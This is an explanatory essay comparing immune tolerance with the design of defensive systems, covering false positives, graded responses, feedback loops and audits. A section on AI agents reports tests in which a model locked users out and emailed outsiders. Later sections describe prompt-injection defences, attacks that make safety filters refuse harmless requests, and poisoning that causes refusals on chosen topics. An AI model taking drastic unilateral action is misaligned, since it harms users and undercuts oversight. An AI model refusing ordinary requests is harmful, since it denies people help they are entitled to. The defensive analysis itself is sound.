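*Dormant pathogenic CD4+ T cells are prevalent in the peripheral repertoire* (Cebula, Kuczma and colleagues, 2019) estimated how many T cells need this restraint. The researchers used mice engineered so that a toxin would kill only their regulatory T cells. After five days of injections, the mice developed fatal autoimmunity on the sixth or seventh day. They made long-lived laboratory copies of the remaining helper T cells and mixed them with dendritic cells from healthy mice. About 33% reacted to the body's own protein fragments,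 compared with almost none of the copies made from healthy mice.

Earlier experiments had put the self-reactive share at around 4%. The higher figure may be an overestimate, because self-reactive cells multiply once the restraint is gone and so make up more of the sample. But in a related strain, the researchers found identical receptors on cells that reacted and on non-reactive cells from healthy mice, so the receptor alone didn't determine whether a cell would attack.

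An engineered defence can have the same hidden weakness. If a reviewer quietly cancels nearly all of a detector's false alarms, the operator may think the detector is accurate until the reviewer is away. Counting the alarms that each safeguard stops would show how much the defence depends on that safeguard.

### How suppression can separate self from foreign

Regulatory T cells might help the immune system tell self from foreign, as well as weaken every attack. In *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations*, Furusawa and Yamaguchi (2016) built a model in which these cells improve discrimination even though individual receptors are bad at it.

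The model contains 1,000 antigen-presenting cells, each displaying one protein fragment. T cells attach to them at random, stay longer when their receptors fit better, and can divide only while attached. Of the T cells that enter, 90% are ordinary and 10% are regulatory. Because deletion in the thymus is incomplete, a typical ordinary T cell stays attached to a foreign fragment only about 1.7 times as long as to a self fragment. Receptors vary so much that even the best single cutoff for attachment time would misclassify about 35% of encounters with each kind of fragment. Regulatory T cells stay attached longer to self fragments than to foreign ones.

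Attached regulatory T cells slow the division of every T cell, whatever it recognises:

chance of dividing = α / (1 + β × N)

Here N is the number of regulatory T cells attached anywhere in the system, α sets the basic rate of division, and β sets the strength of the suppression. In the main simulation, α = 30 and β = 10, so an attached T cell has about a 3% chance of dividing in each time step when N is 100, and about a 6% chance when N is 50.

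During an infection, foreign fragments replace self fragments on some antigen-presenting cells. Regulatory T cells stay on these cells for less time, so N falls and all T cells divide faster. They then compete for places on the antigen-presenting cells, and the ordinary T cells that best bind the foreign fragment take over. If the antigen-presenting cells display more of one self fragment instead, more regulatory T cells attach and suppression continues.

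In the simulations, the number of ordinary T cells rose sharply once a foreign fragment occupied about 10% of the antigen-presenting cells, but hardly changed when the fragment was the body's own. Without regulatory T cells, the number rose in both cases, and no value of α separated self from foreign nearly as well as when regulatory T cells were present.

Like a quorum, this pools weak evidence from many cells, but the evidence is about how normal the surroundings look. A company could similarly let its defence respond more strongly when an unusually large share of all activity is unfamiliar. The drawback, in the model, is that a foreign fragment on fewer than 10% of the cells provokes little response. Likewise, a small attack amid plenty of normal activity would leave the company's defence restrained.

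The simulation shows that such a mechanism could work, but not that the body relies on it. Furusawa and Yamaguchi assumed how receptor strengths are distributed and left out chemical signals that affect T cell growth. The separation was best when regulatory T cells had only a moderate preference for self. When the preference was strong, they also suppressed the response to foreign fragments.

### What happens when doctors release the brakes

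Tumours can attract regulatory T cells and use other restraints to avoid attack. Checkpoint drugs treat cancer by blocking some of these restraints, so their effects also show what the restraints do in people.

Two of the main targets are CTLA-4 and PD-1. Chye, Allen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insights Into the Host Contribution of Endocrine Associated Immune-Related Adverse Events* that CTLA-4 competes for the B7 molecules that provide costimulation, which makes the second signal harder to get. Regulatory T cells carry a lot of CTLA-4. PD-1 sits on active T cells and weakens their attack when it binds to a partner molecule, mostly in the tissues. The drug ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4, and nivolumab blocks PD-1.

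The main trial in melanoma, CheckMate 067, randomly assigned 945 patients with advanced disease to nivolumab, ipilimumab or both. The survival figures below come from *Final, 10-Year outcomes with nivolumab plus ipilimumab in advanced melanoma* (Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues, 2024), and the rates of severe or life-threatening side effects come from Applied Clinical Trials (2024).

| Treatment | Brake blocked | Severe side effects from treatment | Alive after 10 years |
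|---|---|---|---|
| Nivolumab | PD-1 | 24.6% | 37% |
| Ipilimumab | CTLA-4 | 29.6% | 19% |
| Both drugs | PD-1 and CTLA-4 | 62.6% | 43% |

The side-effect figures include every severe problem that doctors attributed to treatment, so some may not have been immune attacks. If the two drugs had caused severe side effects independently, about 47% of patients taking both would have had at least one. The actual figure was 62.6%, more than the sum of the two separate rates, even though patients on both drugs started with a lower dose of nivolumab. This suggests that each brake partly makes up for the loss of the other.

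The brakes also protect different organs to different degrees. According to Chye and colleagues, thyroid inflammation affects roughly 10–20% of patients on drugs against PD-1 but 1.5–9% of those on drugs against CTLA-4. Bowel inflammation is more common with drugs against CTLA-4. Up to 80% of patients on combined treatment have some immune side effect. Most cases are mild, and fewer than 1% of patients die from them.

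Damage to hormone-producing glands is often permanent, and patients may need replacement hormones for life. The glands have so much spare capacity that doctors usually discover an immune attack only when a gland fails. A defensive AI system can also harm people without anyone noticing. A bank that wrongly blocks a few payments from a small shop may receive no complaints until the shop has lost its customers.

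Removing limits on the immune response can still be the right choice, since advanced melanoma used to kill most patients within a year. However, adding ipilimumab to nivolumab more than doubled the rate of severe side effects, and the added benefit is less certain. Fewer patients died on the combination than on nivolumab alone, but the trial wasn't designed to compare those two groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

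Loosening restraints briefly may be enough. Among patients who stopped the combination treatment early because of side effects and were alive at six months, 43% were still alive at ten years. Similarly, an operator facing an unusually dangerous attack could loosen a defensive AI system's restraints for a few hours instead of permanently.

### Slowing down a suspicious program

By 2000, commercial intrusion detectors could automatically cut connections and shut down programs. In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) argued that companies couldn't use these features widely because the risk of disconnecting a legitimate user was too high. They also thought it impossible to eliminate false positives. Their alternative, pH (short for "process homeostasis"), continually makes small corrections, much as a body regulates its temperature.

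pH watches system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to do things such as opening a file. It learns which calls normally come shortly before which others in each program. A call is anomalous if one of the five calls before it has never occurred in that position during training. pH then counts the anomalies among the program's last 128 calls and delays every further call:

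delay = 2ⁿ × k

where n is the number of recent anomalies and k is a setting. There is no delay when n is zero. With k at 0.04 seconds, the value in the experiments, the delay grows as follows.

| Recent anomalies | Delay for each system call |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| 4 | 0.64 seconds |
| 8 | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 2.7 minutes |
| 16 | 44 minutes |

A single anomaly delays the program by about ten seconds in total, after which it runs at full speed again. A cluster of anomalies can bring it almost to a halt, and every attack the researchers had studied produced such a cluster. pH can also stop a program from launching other programs once the program's anomalies pass a limit. Somayaji and Forrest tried both responses against three attacks that would give an intruder full control of a Linux computer.

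| Attack | Delays alone | Blocking program launches |
|---|---|---|
| Secret password built into a remote login service | Slowed the intruder, who still got in | Stopped it |
| Memory overflow in the same service | Slowed the intruder, who still got in | Stopped it |
| Flaw in Linux, exploited through a mail program | Stopped it in practice, with delays of at least two hours | No effect |

Each response failed against at least one of the three attacks, but together they covered them all. The monitoring itself caused little slowdown. Compiling the Linux kernel took 4% longer, and a video game ran at almost the same speed.

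The researchers also ran pH on their own computers, where its false alarms were more troublesome. A clock and a battery monitor slowed down when the user switched desktops. More seriously, pH sometimes delayed the program that controls the screen, which could freeze the user's whole session. Such programs make many repetitive calls, so pH treated its record of their normal behaviour as complete too soon. Starting and stopping the screen program a few times during training avoided most of the trouble.

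A delay is therefore mild only if nothing important is waiting for the program. A long delay can also make other software stop waiting for it, which has the same effect as shutting it down. Some delays also never expired. In the overflow attack, the intruder's command shell inherited a delay of 0.64 seconds per call and kept it permanently, because the shell's behaviour was too varied for pH to finish learning. An honest user's shell could be slowed permanently for the same reason.

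The tests were small, and Somayaji and Forrest didn't measure how often pH delayed legitimate programs. They pointed out that delaying also gives the computer time for a slower, more careful analysis.

### A ladder of responses

pH uses a continuous scale, but most defences choose from a list of responses. The cost threshold can determine how far up the list to go. Moving to a harsher response is worthwhile when

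p > ΔH / (ΔH + ΔB)

where p is the probability that the threat is real, ΔH is the extra harm the harsher response would do to an innocent person, and ΔB is the extra damage it would prevent if the threat were real.

The table applies this to an employee's account that an intruder may have taken over. All the figures are invented, including the 1,000 units of damage that an unopposed intruder would do.

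| Response | Harm if the employee is innocent | Damage prevented if the threat is real | Move up to this response if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the activity in detail | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Slow the account down | 2 | 300 | 0.8% |
| Suspend it for an hour | 30 | 700 | 7% |
| Lock it until somebody investigates | 150 | 900 | 38% |
| Erase the employee's computer | 1,000 | 950 | 94% |

Erasing the computer does 850 more units of harm to an innocent employee than locking the account, and prevents only 50 more units of damage if the attack is real. So erasing is the better choice only when the probability of a real attack is above 850 / (850 + 50), or 94%. If the operator compared erasing with doing nothing, the threshold would be 51%. Having a good reversible response therefore raises the evidence needed for an irreversible one.

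At a 10% probability, the company should suspend the account for an hour and use the time to call the employee. If the employee explains the activity, the probability falls and the company can lift the suspension. If the employee says they weren't using the account, the company has grounds to lock it.

The harm a response does depends on who is affected. An hour without access may only annoy an accountant in a quiet week, but it could endanger a patient if a nurse needs the account to read medical records. A company that rates the severity of responses with one table for everybody will treat some severe responses as mild.

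### Rate limits, expiry and rollback

A rate limit caps how many responses a defence can carry out in a given time. If a faulty rule flags all 10,000 accounts at a company, a defence without a limit locks everybody out within minutes, including the people who could fix the rule. With a limit of 20 suspensions an hour, it will have suspended 60 accounts if somebody notices the problem after three hours.

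The limit also restrains the defence during a real attack. If intruders have taken over 500 accounts, suspending them at 20 an hour would take more than a day. Reaching the limit should therefore alert a person who can raise it after checking a few cases. The company needs to set lower limits for more harmful responses, since it may be able to tolerate 20 locked accounts but not 20 erased computers.

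Automatic expiry ends a response unless new evidence justifies continuing it. If an innocent person would otherwise wait five days for somebody to review a block, a one-hour expiry cuts the lost time by a factor of 120. An attacker may wait for the hour to pass, so many systems lengthen the block each time they flag the same account. But a detector that misclassifies a night worker's ordinary logins will flag them again the next night. If the system counts each repeated error as new evidence, it will impose its longest blocks on the people it misclassifies most often.

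Rollback means restoring what the response changed. An antivirus program can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, and an access system can record a user's permissions before removing them. Someone also has to test the restoration, because a saved file is of no use on a computer that can no longer start. Even a perfect rollback can't undo harm outside the system, such as a missed flight or a night without a hotel room.

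### The CrowdStrike update

Limits also matter when a defence fails without misclassifying anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection settings to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis traced the crash to a mismatch. The new settings required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have used. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to read it.

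The 2010 McAfee update caused similar damage by classifying a genuine Windows file as a virus. Falcon did not misclassify a harmless file or person, so a more accurate detector would not have prevented the crash. The programming error became a worldwide failure because the update went to all these computers at about the same time. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

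If the company had first sent the update to a random 1% of the 8.5 million computers and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed. A staged release can also expose misclassifications that affect rare configurations. Eight or nine of those 85,000 computers would have a configuration found on one in 10,000, but someone would have to check them separately for problems.

CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them. Customers in the last stage wait longest for protection against new attacks. If there are four stages an hour apart, they wait three hours. That delay is usually acceptable, but a company might shorten the stages when an attack is already spreading.

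### AI agents that act against their users

An AI agent with access to a company's files and accounts can act as a defensive system without anyone intending it to, if it finds apparent evidence of a crime and responds.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes pre-release tests in which testers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line, and instructions encouraging it to take initiative. The model often took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police. The conditions were artificial, so the tests don't show how often the model would do this in ordinary work. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

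This risk is greater when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, of which 100 involve serious fraud. If they detect 90 of these and wrongly see fraud in 0.1% of the others, they will accuse about 1,000 innocent users, and only about 8% of their accusations will be right. With the invented costs in the table of responses, an 8% chance of fraud would justify a one-hour pause but not a lockout.

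An agent also tends to know less than a human investigator. Two sets of accounts may look like fraud to an agent that hasn't seen the email explaining that one is a draft. The agent could ask about the discrepancy, or stop working on the accounts and say why. Both responses are easy to reverse, and an innocent user can quickly clear up the mistake.

Instructions to be cautious may not be enough, because the agent's judgement has gone wrong. An authorisation check that runs separately from the model can still stop the agent from locking accounts or emailing outsiders. The agent may also need a way to report concerns to somebody other than the user, since asking a real fraudster to explain gives them a chance to destroy evidence.

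## How one error spreads, and how attackers provoke errors

A wrongful response can create what looks like evidence for more wrongful responses. The errors may then continue after their original cause has gone, as in some autoimmune diseases. Attackers can also provoke errors to turn a defence against the people it protects.

### How an immune attack widens

An immune attack on one target can spread to others, a process immunologists call epitope spreading. An epitope is the part of a molecule that an immune cell recognises. *Epitope Spreading in Immune-Mediated Glomerulonephritis* explains that tissue damage and inflammation can expose epitopes that immune cells rarely encountered before.

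The process begins when immune cells damage tissue for any reason. Dying cells release hidden proteins along with danger signals, and antigen-presenting cells display fragments of these proteins to T cells that have never been active. Some T cells that escaped deletion in the thymus recognise the fragments and join the attack, which causes more damage and releases more proteins. Rutkowska (2026) notes in *Epitope spreading in multiple sclerosis is shaped by the spatial organisation* that the new T cells can sustain the damage without the original target.

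B cells can widen an attack too. According to *B Lymphocytes*, a B cell that recognises one part of a protein can take in the whole protein, or a cluster of proteins. It then displays fragments from all of it, so it can activate T cells against parts it doesn't recognise itself.

The best evidence comes from mice with a disease resembling multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells attack myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Researchers provoked the disease by immunising mice with one fragment of a myelin protein. At first the T cells responded only to that fragment, but during relapses they also responded to a second. Rutkowska reports that making the mice tolerant of the second fragment alone greatly reduced relapses, even though their T cells still reacted to the first. *Antigen Presentation, Autoantigens, and Immune Regulation in Multiple Sclerosis* adds that T cells against the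 later targets could cause disease in other animals. The response to these later targets therefore helped cause the relapses.

Spreading doesn't explain every chronic attack. Some mice with a very narrow range of T cell receptors relapse without detectable spreading, and studies of human patients have produced conflicting results on how often the targets change. *Inter-molecular epitope spreading does not lead to extension of autoimmunity* found that spreading was limited in a model of autoimmune kidney disease, where the attack reached new proteins but stayed within the original tissue.

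The same mechanism can be useful, because a virus that changes one of its proteins may still face T cells that already recognise the others. Tolerance can spread too. In diabetes-prone mice, a calming response to one protein from insulin-producing cells led to calming responses to other proteins.

### A loop with a gain

Let g be the average number of further wrongful responses that each wrongful response triggers. Engineers call this number the gain of the loop. One original error leads to g more, those lead to g² more, and so on:

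total = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − g). If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until there is no one left to flag.

| Gain (g) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 51 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 19 | 1,281 | No limit |

Small changes in g matter most when g is close to 1. Cutting it from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the eventual total, from 20 to 10. Halving the number of original errors also halves the total when g is below 1, but when g is 1.1, it only delays the growth by about seven rounds.

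An operator can't conclude from a few harmless early errors that g is below 1. Some errors trigger several more and others trigger none. If the number of errors each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, about 82% of chains die out even when g is 1.1. The operator may therefore see four harmless incidents before one that keeps growing.

### Suspicion by association

Suppose a bank's fraud detector raises the risk score of anyone who has exchanged money with a flagged customer, and each customer has exchanged money with 40 others. If the higher scores cause the bank to wrongly flag 1% of those contacts, g is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4, and each original error leads to a total of about 1.7 errors, including itself. If the bank wrongly flags 3%, g is 1.2 and the errors keep spreading.

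The bank could wait for an investigator to confirm the first case before passing on any suspicion. If investigators clear 80% of wrongly flagged customers, g falls from 1.2 to 0.24, and the total is about 1.3. Real contacts overlap, so the errors would stop reaching new people sooner than the formula predicts, but they would also concentrate on the same family or community.

Detectors that learn from their own alarms can create a similar loop. If a bank blocks a genuine payment and nobody complains, it may record the payment as fraud. The next version of the detector then learns from the mislabeled payment and becomes more likely to block similar ones. The bank can prevent this by leaving unconfirmed blocks out of the training data. The random samples that some banks already review also help, because the detector doesn't choose them.

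Shared blocklists copy errors between organisations. If one company wrongly lists an internet address and 200 others automatically import its list, all 201 will wrongly block that address. If those companies then publish their own blocklists, a newcomer may find the address on dozens of them and mistake the copies for independent confirmation. Even after the first company corrects its list, it may import the error again from another company.

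Each entry should therefore record who made the original observation and on what evidence. Companies can then count original observations instead of copies, and remove an entry when its source withdraws it. AI agents that share defensive rules, as Shen and colleagues propose with their vaccines, would need the same safeguard.

### Patrols that follow earlier patrols

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers then record the crimes they find, and these records influence where the software sends them next. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop with an urn, a container of red and black balls representing two neighbourhoods:

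1. Draw a ball at random and send an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat the next day.

If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the model never reliably learns this. Each neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

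A small difference in crime has an even stronger effect. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the second eventually gets all the patrols, rather than the 52% it would get if patrols were proportional to crime.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight in this example, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second neighbourhood about 54% of patrols, close to the correct share. The error is larger when crime rates differ more.

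The researchers' correction is to discard some of the crimes that police discover. The chance of discarding a record equals the share of patrols that went to that neighbourhood. Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and officers find it on 10% of visits, but the first gets 90% of patrols:

| | First neighbourhood | Second neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in 1,000 days | 900 | 100 |
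| Crimes found | 90 | 10 |
| Share of records discarded | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9 |

The numbers of records kept are now equal, as the crime rates are. Weighting each record less where patrols are more frequent would have the same effect without discarding data.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, which had 609 and 379. Estimates of actual drug use suggested that the area with 609 should get 56.7% of patrols. When the urn model used only crimes that police discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to that area. With the correction, it settled near the right share. They also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial program. Its predictions varied widely between runs without the correction. The correction kept them around the right value, though they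 were still noisy.

These results assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents report it equally well everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting is uneven and that the correction may then fail. The correction also cannot remove false records, so if officers in one neighbourhood often mistake harmless behaviour for crime, the corrected software will learn their mistakes.

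Other defenders can apply the same principle by accounting for how much they investigate. If two shops have the same number of payments and the same fraud rate, a bank that investigates 90% of payments at one and 10% at the other will find nine times as much fraud at the first.

### A defence that learns from users' corrections

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection for AI agents that treats its own decisions as weak evidence. AgentAntibody keeps a memory of attack patterns, called antibodies. Each pattern describes what a piece of text is meant to make the agent do, how it does so, and how this affects the user's task. It also lists conditions that should be present in an attack, and exclusions that mark harmless cases.

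A language model scores from 0 to 1 how well new text fits each of the three parts of the description. The system then calculates

match = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3 × G

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores and G is the share of the listed conditions that are present. G is zero if any exclusion applies. If the match reaches the pattern's threshold, the system can remove the suspicious text, restrict one action, change the plan or ask the user.

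Suppose the system has learned to stop outsiders from getting internal documents, with a threshold of 0.6. A request from the company's auditor scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and all the conditions are present, so the match is 0.8. This is above the threshold, so the system blocks the request. The user marks the block as a false positive. The system can then add an exclusion for approved auditors, which reduces the match for their requests to zero without weakening the rule for everyone else.

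Different kinds of evidence change the memory in different ways:

| Evidence | Permitted change |
|---|---|
| User reports an attack that no pattern matched | Create a new pattern |
| User reports an attack that succeeded despite a match | Strengthen the response or broaden the pattern |
| User marks a false positive | Narrow the pattern, add an exclusion or raise the threshold |
| System blocks something and the user says nothing | Record it, and add a condition only if it recurs across different incidents |

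The measure in the last row keeps a detector from learning from its own unreviewed alarms, because an unreviewed block can't lower the threshold or make the response harsher. The system also replays the event that prompted a change before saving it, and rejects a correction for a false positive if the new version would still block the harmless action.

Weng and colleagues tested AgentAntibody on three sets of tasks with four language models. In LatentBoundaryBench, which they created, the attacks fit the user's request but break a limit the user never stated. They also tested a version of AgentAntibody that started with patterns written by three experienced users of AI agents. The table averages the results for the four models.

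| | No defence | AgentAntibody | With prewritten patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 37% | 4% | 1% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDyn | 37% | 9% | 4% |
| Successful attacks, LatentBoundaryBench | 89% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDyn | 63% | 63% | 52% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, LatentBoundaryBench | 98% | 96% | 97% |

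When AgentAntibody started with an empty memory, it prevented little ordinary work except on AgentDojo. The prewritten patterns stopped more attacks but also prevented more ordinary work on AgentDyn, where agents often have to follow helpful instructions from other people.

When the system abandoned the whole task after any match instead of responding narrowly, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell only from 3.8% to 2.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 57.5% to 13.8%.

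The experiments don't isolate the benefit of letting users mark false positives. When Weng and colleagues stopped the system from revising existing patterns, attacks succeeded more often and the agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks. But that change also removed revisions based on successful attacks. The method also depends on users noticing errors, and an attacker might persuade a user to mark a real attack as harmless.

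### Molecular mimicry and multiple sclerosis

Some infections may provoke the immune system to attack the body because part of the microbe resembles part of the body, which immunologists call molecular mimicry. A T cell or antibody that responds to the microbe can also bind to the body's own protein. Resemblance can also help a microbe evade detection, because the thymus deletes T cells that react to the body's own proteins, including some that would have recognized the microbe.

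The best-known example involves Epstein–Barr virus, which infects more than 90% of adults and stays in their B cells for life. *Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis* (Bjornevik, Cortese and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 10 million young adults in the US military, 955 of whom developed multiple sclerosis during their service. The risk rose 32-fold after infection with Epstein–Barr virus but didn't rise after infection with other viruses, including cytomegalovirus, which spreads in a similar way. A blood marker of nerve damage also increased only after Epstein–Barr infection.

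This is strong evidence that the virus helps cause the disease, but it doesn't show how. Lanz, Brewer and colleagues (2022), in *Clonally expanded B cells in multiple sclerosis bind EBV EBNA1 and GlialCAM*, looked for mimicry by producing 148 antibodies from B cells in the spinal fluid of nine patients. One antibody bound both EBNA1, a protein from the virus, and GlialCAM, a protein in the brain. They reconstructed the antibody's unmutated form, which already bound EBNA1 almost as strongly. This suggests that the B cell first responded to the virus and came to recognise the brain protein later. Immunising mice with EBNA1 also worsened a disease like multiple sclerosis.

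However, *The EBV-MS connection* reports that only 20–25% of patients have antibodies that react to both proteins, and that some healthy people have antibodies to them too. T cells show a similar pattern with another brain protein, ANO2, which also resembles part of EBNA1. Meinl and Münz (2026), in *Triggering multiple sclerosis*, cite a study that found T cells against ANO2 in 57% of patients and about 15% of other people. Klotz, Wattjes and Kuhlmann (2026), in *Multiple sclerosis*, report that in mice these T cells worsened existing brain inflammation but couldn't start the disease alone.

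The virus may also imitate a confirmation signal. A B cell that captures myelin normally dies unless a helper T cell sends it this signal. In a mouse experiment that Meinl and Münz describe, a viral protein called LMP1 supplied a similar signal, and the B cells survived and damaged myelin. But those B cells recognised a protein targeted in a different human disease, so researchers still need to find the corresponding target in multiple sclerosis.

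Only about one in 1,000 people infected with Epstein–Barr virus develops multiple sclerosis, typically five to ten years after infection. Meinl and Münz suggest that several failures may have to occur in the same person. In *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis*, Schleicher, Zivalj and colleagues (2026) describe one possible sequence, in which mimicry starts the attack and epitope spreading then widens it, but they treat it as unproven.

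A virus can also start such an attack without mimicry. *The intersection of influenza infection and autoimmunity* describes mice infected with Theiler's virus, which persists in the nervous system. Their T cells first attacked the virus, and the resulting damage led to attacks on myelin through epitope spreading. Finding a viral protein that resembles a human one therefore does not show that the resemblance caused the disease.

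### Allergy attacks

Some network defences generate their own blocking rules. When they detect what looks like a new computer worm (a program that copies itself between computers), they identify features common to its traffic and block all traffic with those features. This can stop a worm before anyone has studied it.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker can exploit this by causing the defence to associate harmless features with an attack. The defence then generates a rule that blocks legitimate traffic, so the attacker can shut out users without overloading the network. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack because the defence responds to something harmless as if it were dangerous.

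Testing each new rule on a varied, recent collection of harmless traffic will catch many bad rules, but not those that block only harmless traffic missing from the collection. A company can also run a new rule without letting it block anything and check what it would have blocked.

### Making safety filters refuse ordinary users

AI models can learn to refuse harmless requests even without an attacker. During safety training, developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless wording, such as "Can you help me". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models can learn to associate this wording with refusal, and then reject harmless requests that resemble it. Training the models to answer harmless requests containing the same wording reduced the problem and balanced safety and helpfulness better than earlier methods did.

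An attacker can create such associations deliberately. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attacks that make safety filters reject ordinary requests. The attacker either tampers with text that a user's software adds to every request or corrupts the model's training data. In one test, an attacker who could inspect the internal workings of the filter Llama Guard 3 and alter the user's software made it block more than 97% of harmless requests. The test didn't measure how easily an outsider without that access could do the same, but it shows that good results on normal requests don't guarantee good results under attack.

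Corrupted training data can also make a model refuse requests about a particular group. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that a small share of corrupted examples made models refuse 68% of requests on the chosen topics, while their safety scores stayed high. Safety tests mostly check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a model can pass them while refusing people it should help.

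An overall refusal rate can hide the problem if the group is small, as the average did for the night staff's logins. The developer therefore needs to test each group separately with requests that any working model should answer. Sending these requests regularly through the software customers use would also help reveal tampering outside the model.

Protecting the data an AI system relies on is as important as testing its output. Developers can record where training examples came from, restrict who can change them, and compare a newly trained model with the previous version before releasing it. Software that adds text to users' requests can check that nobody has altered that text.

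### Limits on automatic rules

A defence can limit the damage from a bad rule even if it fails to detect that an attacker provoked the rule. Suppose a company rejects any automatic rule that would block more than 0.1% of recent harmless traffic. An attacker who provokes 100 rules that pass this test could still block up to 10% of that traffic. The company therefore needs a limit, such as 0.5%, on what all the automatic rules block together. It also needs separate limits for small groups of users, since a rule that blocks 0.1% of traffic may block everyone at one small office.

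A person should approve any rule that exceeds these limits before it takes effect. The reviewer needs to see the suspected attack that produced the rule and examples of the legitimate traffic it would block. An attacker may try to overwhelm reviewers by provoking hundreds of broad rules. A sudden increase in such rules is a warning sign, and the company can stop generating rules from the suspicious source while somebody investigates.

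Waiting for approval can give a real threat time to spread. If a worm doubles the number of infected computers every ten minutes, an hour's delay multiplies that number by 64. While it waits, the company could slow down the matching traffic or isolate the computers with the clearest signs of infection, using a temporary rule that expires unless a reviewer renews it.

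## Finding wrongful responses and putting them right

To limit how much legitimate traffic its rules block, a company has to know which blocked traffic was legitimate, and most defences are bad at finding this out. Correction, the last stage of a defence, therefore has to include looking for wrongful responses that nobody has reported.

### Why defences undercount their errors

If a bank accepts a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually complains, so the bank learns of its mistake. If it blocks a genuine payment, the customer may just use another card. A thief whose payment is blocked also moves on, so the two cases look the same in the bank's records.

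Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the defence learns the true outcome, or label, only for cases it handled in a certain way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that nobody can assess how accurate people or machines are on cases that have no labels. According to *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), error measures that depend on the true outcome can't be determined in this situation without further assumptions. One common assumption is that blocked cases resemble accepted cases with the same recorded details. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a human decision-maker, such as a judge, may have acted on information that isn't in the records.

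Complaints reveal some of the missing outcomes, but many people don't complain. They may not know that a defence flagged them, or they may think that complaining is hopeless or takes more time than it's worth.

A response can also create evidence against an innocent person. Someone who repays a benefit because the tax office demanded it will appear in the records as someone who wasn't entitled to it. If a platform wrongly suspends a user and the user then opens a second account, that account looks like an attempt to evade the suspension.

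Operators see their detector's false negatives much more clearly than its false positives. This gives them a reason to keep making the detector stricter, even when wrongful responses already do more harm than missed threats.

### Measuring the hidden errors

Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 payments in a month as suspected fraud. Customers complain about 1,500 of them, and investigators find that 1,200 of those were genuine and 300 were fraudulent. The bank doesn't know how many of the other 8,500 were genuine. The share of blocks that were wrongful could therefore be anywhere from 12%, if all 8,500 were fraudulent, to 97%, if all were genuine.

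The bank can narrow this range by investigating a random sample of blocks, including ones that nobody complained about. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026), a study of how the NBA reviews its basketball referees, notes that adding a random audit to a targeted one gives unbiased estimates, provided the auditor knows each case's chance of selection.

Suppose investigators examine 400 of the 10,000 blocks, chosen at random. They find that 240 of the payments were genuine and 120 were fraudulent, and they can't settle the other 40. If those 40 were all fraudulent, the wrongful share in the sample is 60%. Its standard error is

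√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.024

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%. If the 40 were all genuine, the share is 70%, and the interval extends to about 74%. The bank can therefore estimate that it wrongly blocked between 5,500 and 7,400 payments, although it upheld only 1,200 complaints. Its false-positive rate is between 0.055% and 0.074%, about five times the 0.012% that complaints suggest. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but only better investigation could settle the unresolved cases.

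To avoid automation bias, the investigators should work from the original evidence, without seeing the detector's score or any later penalties.

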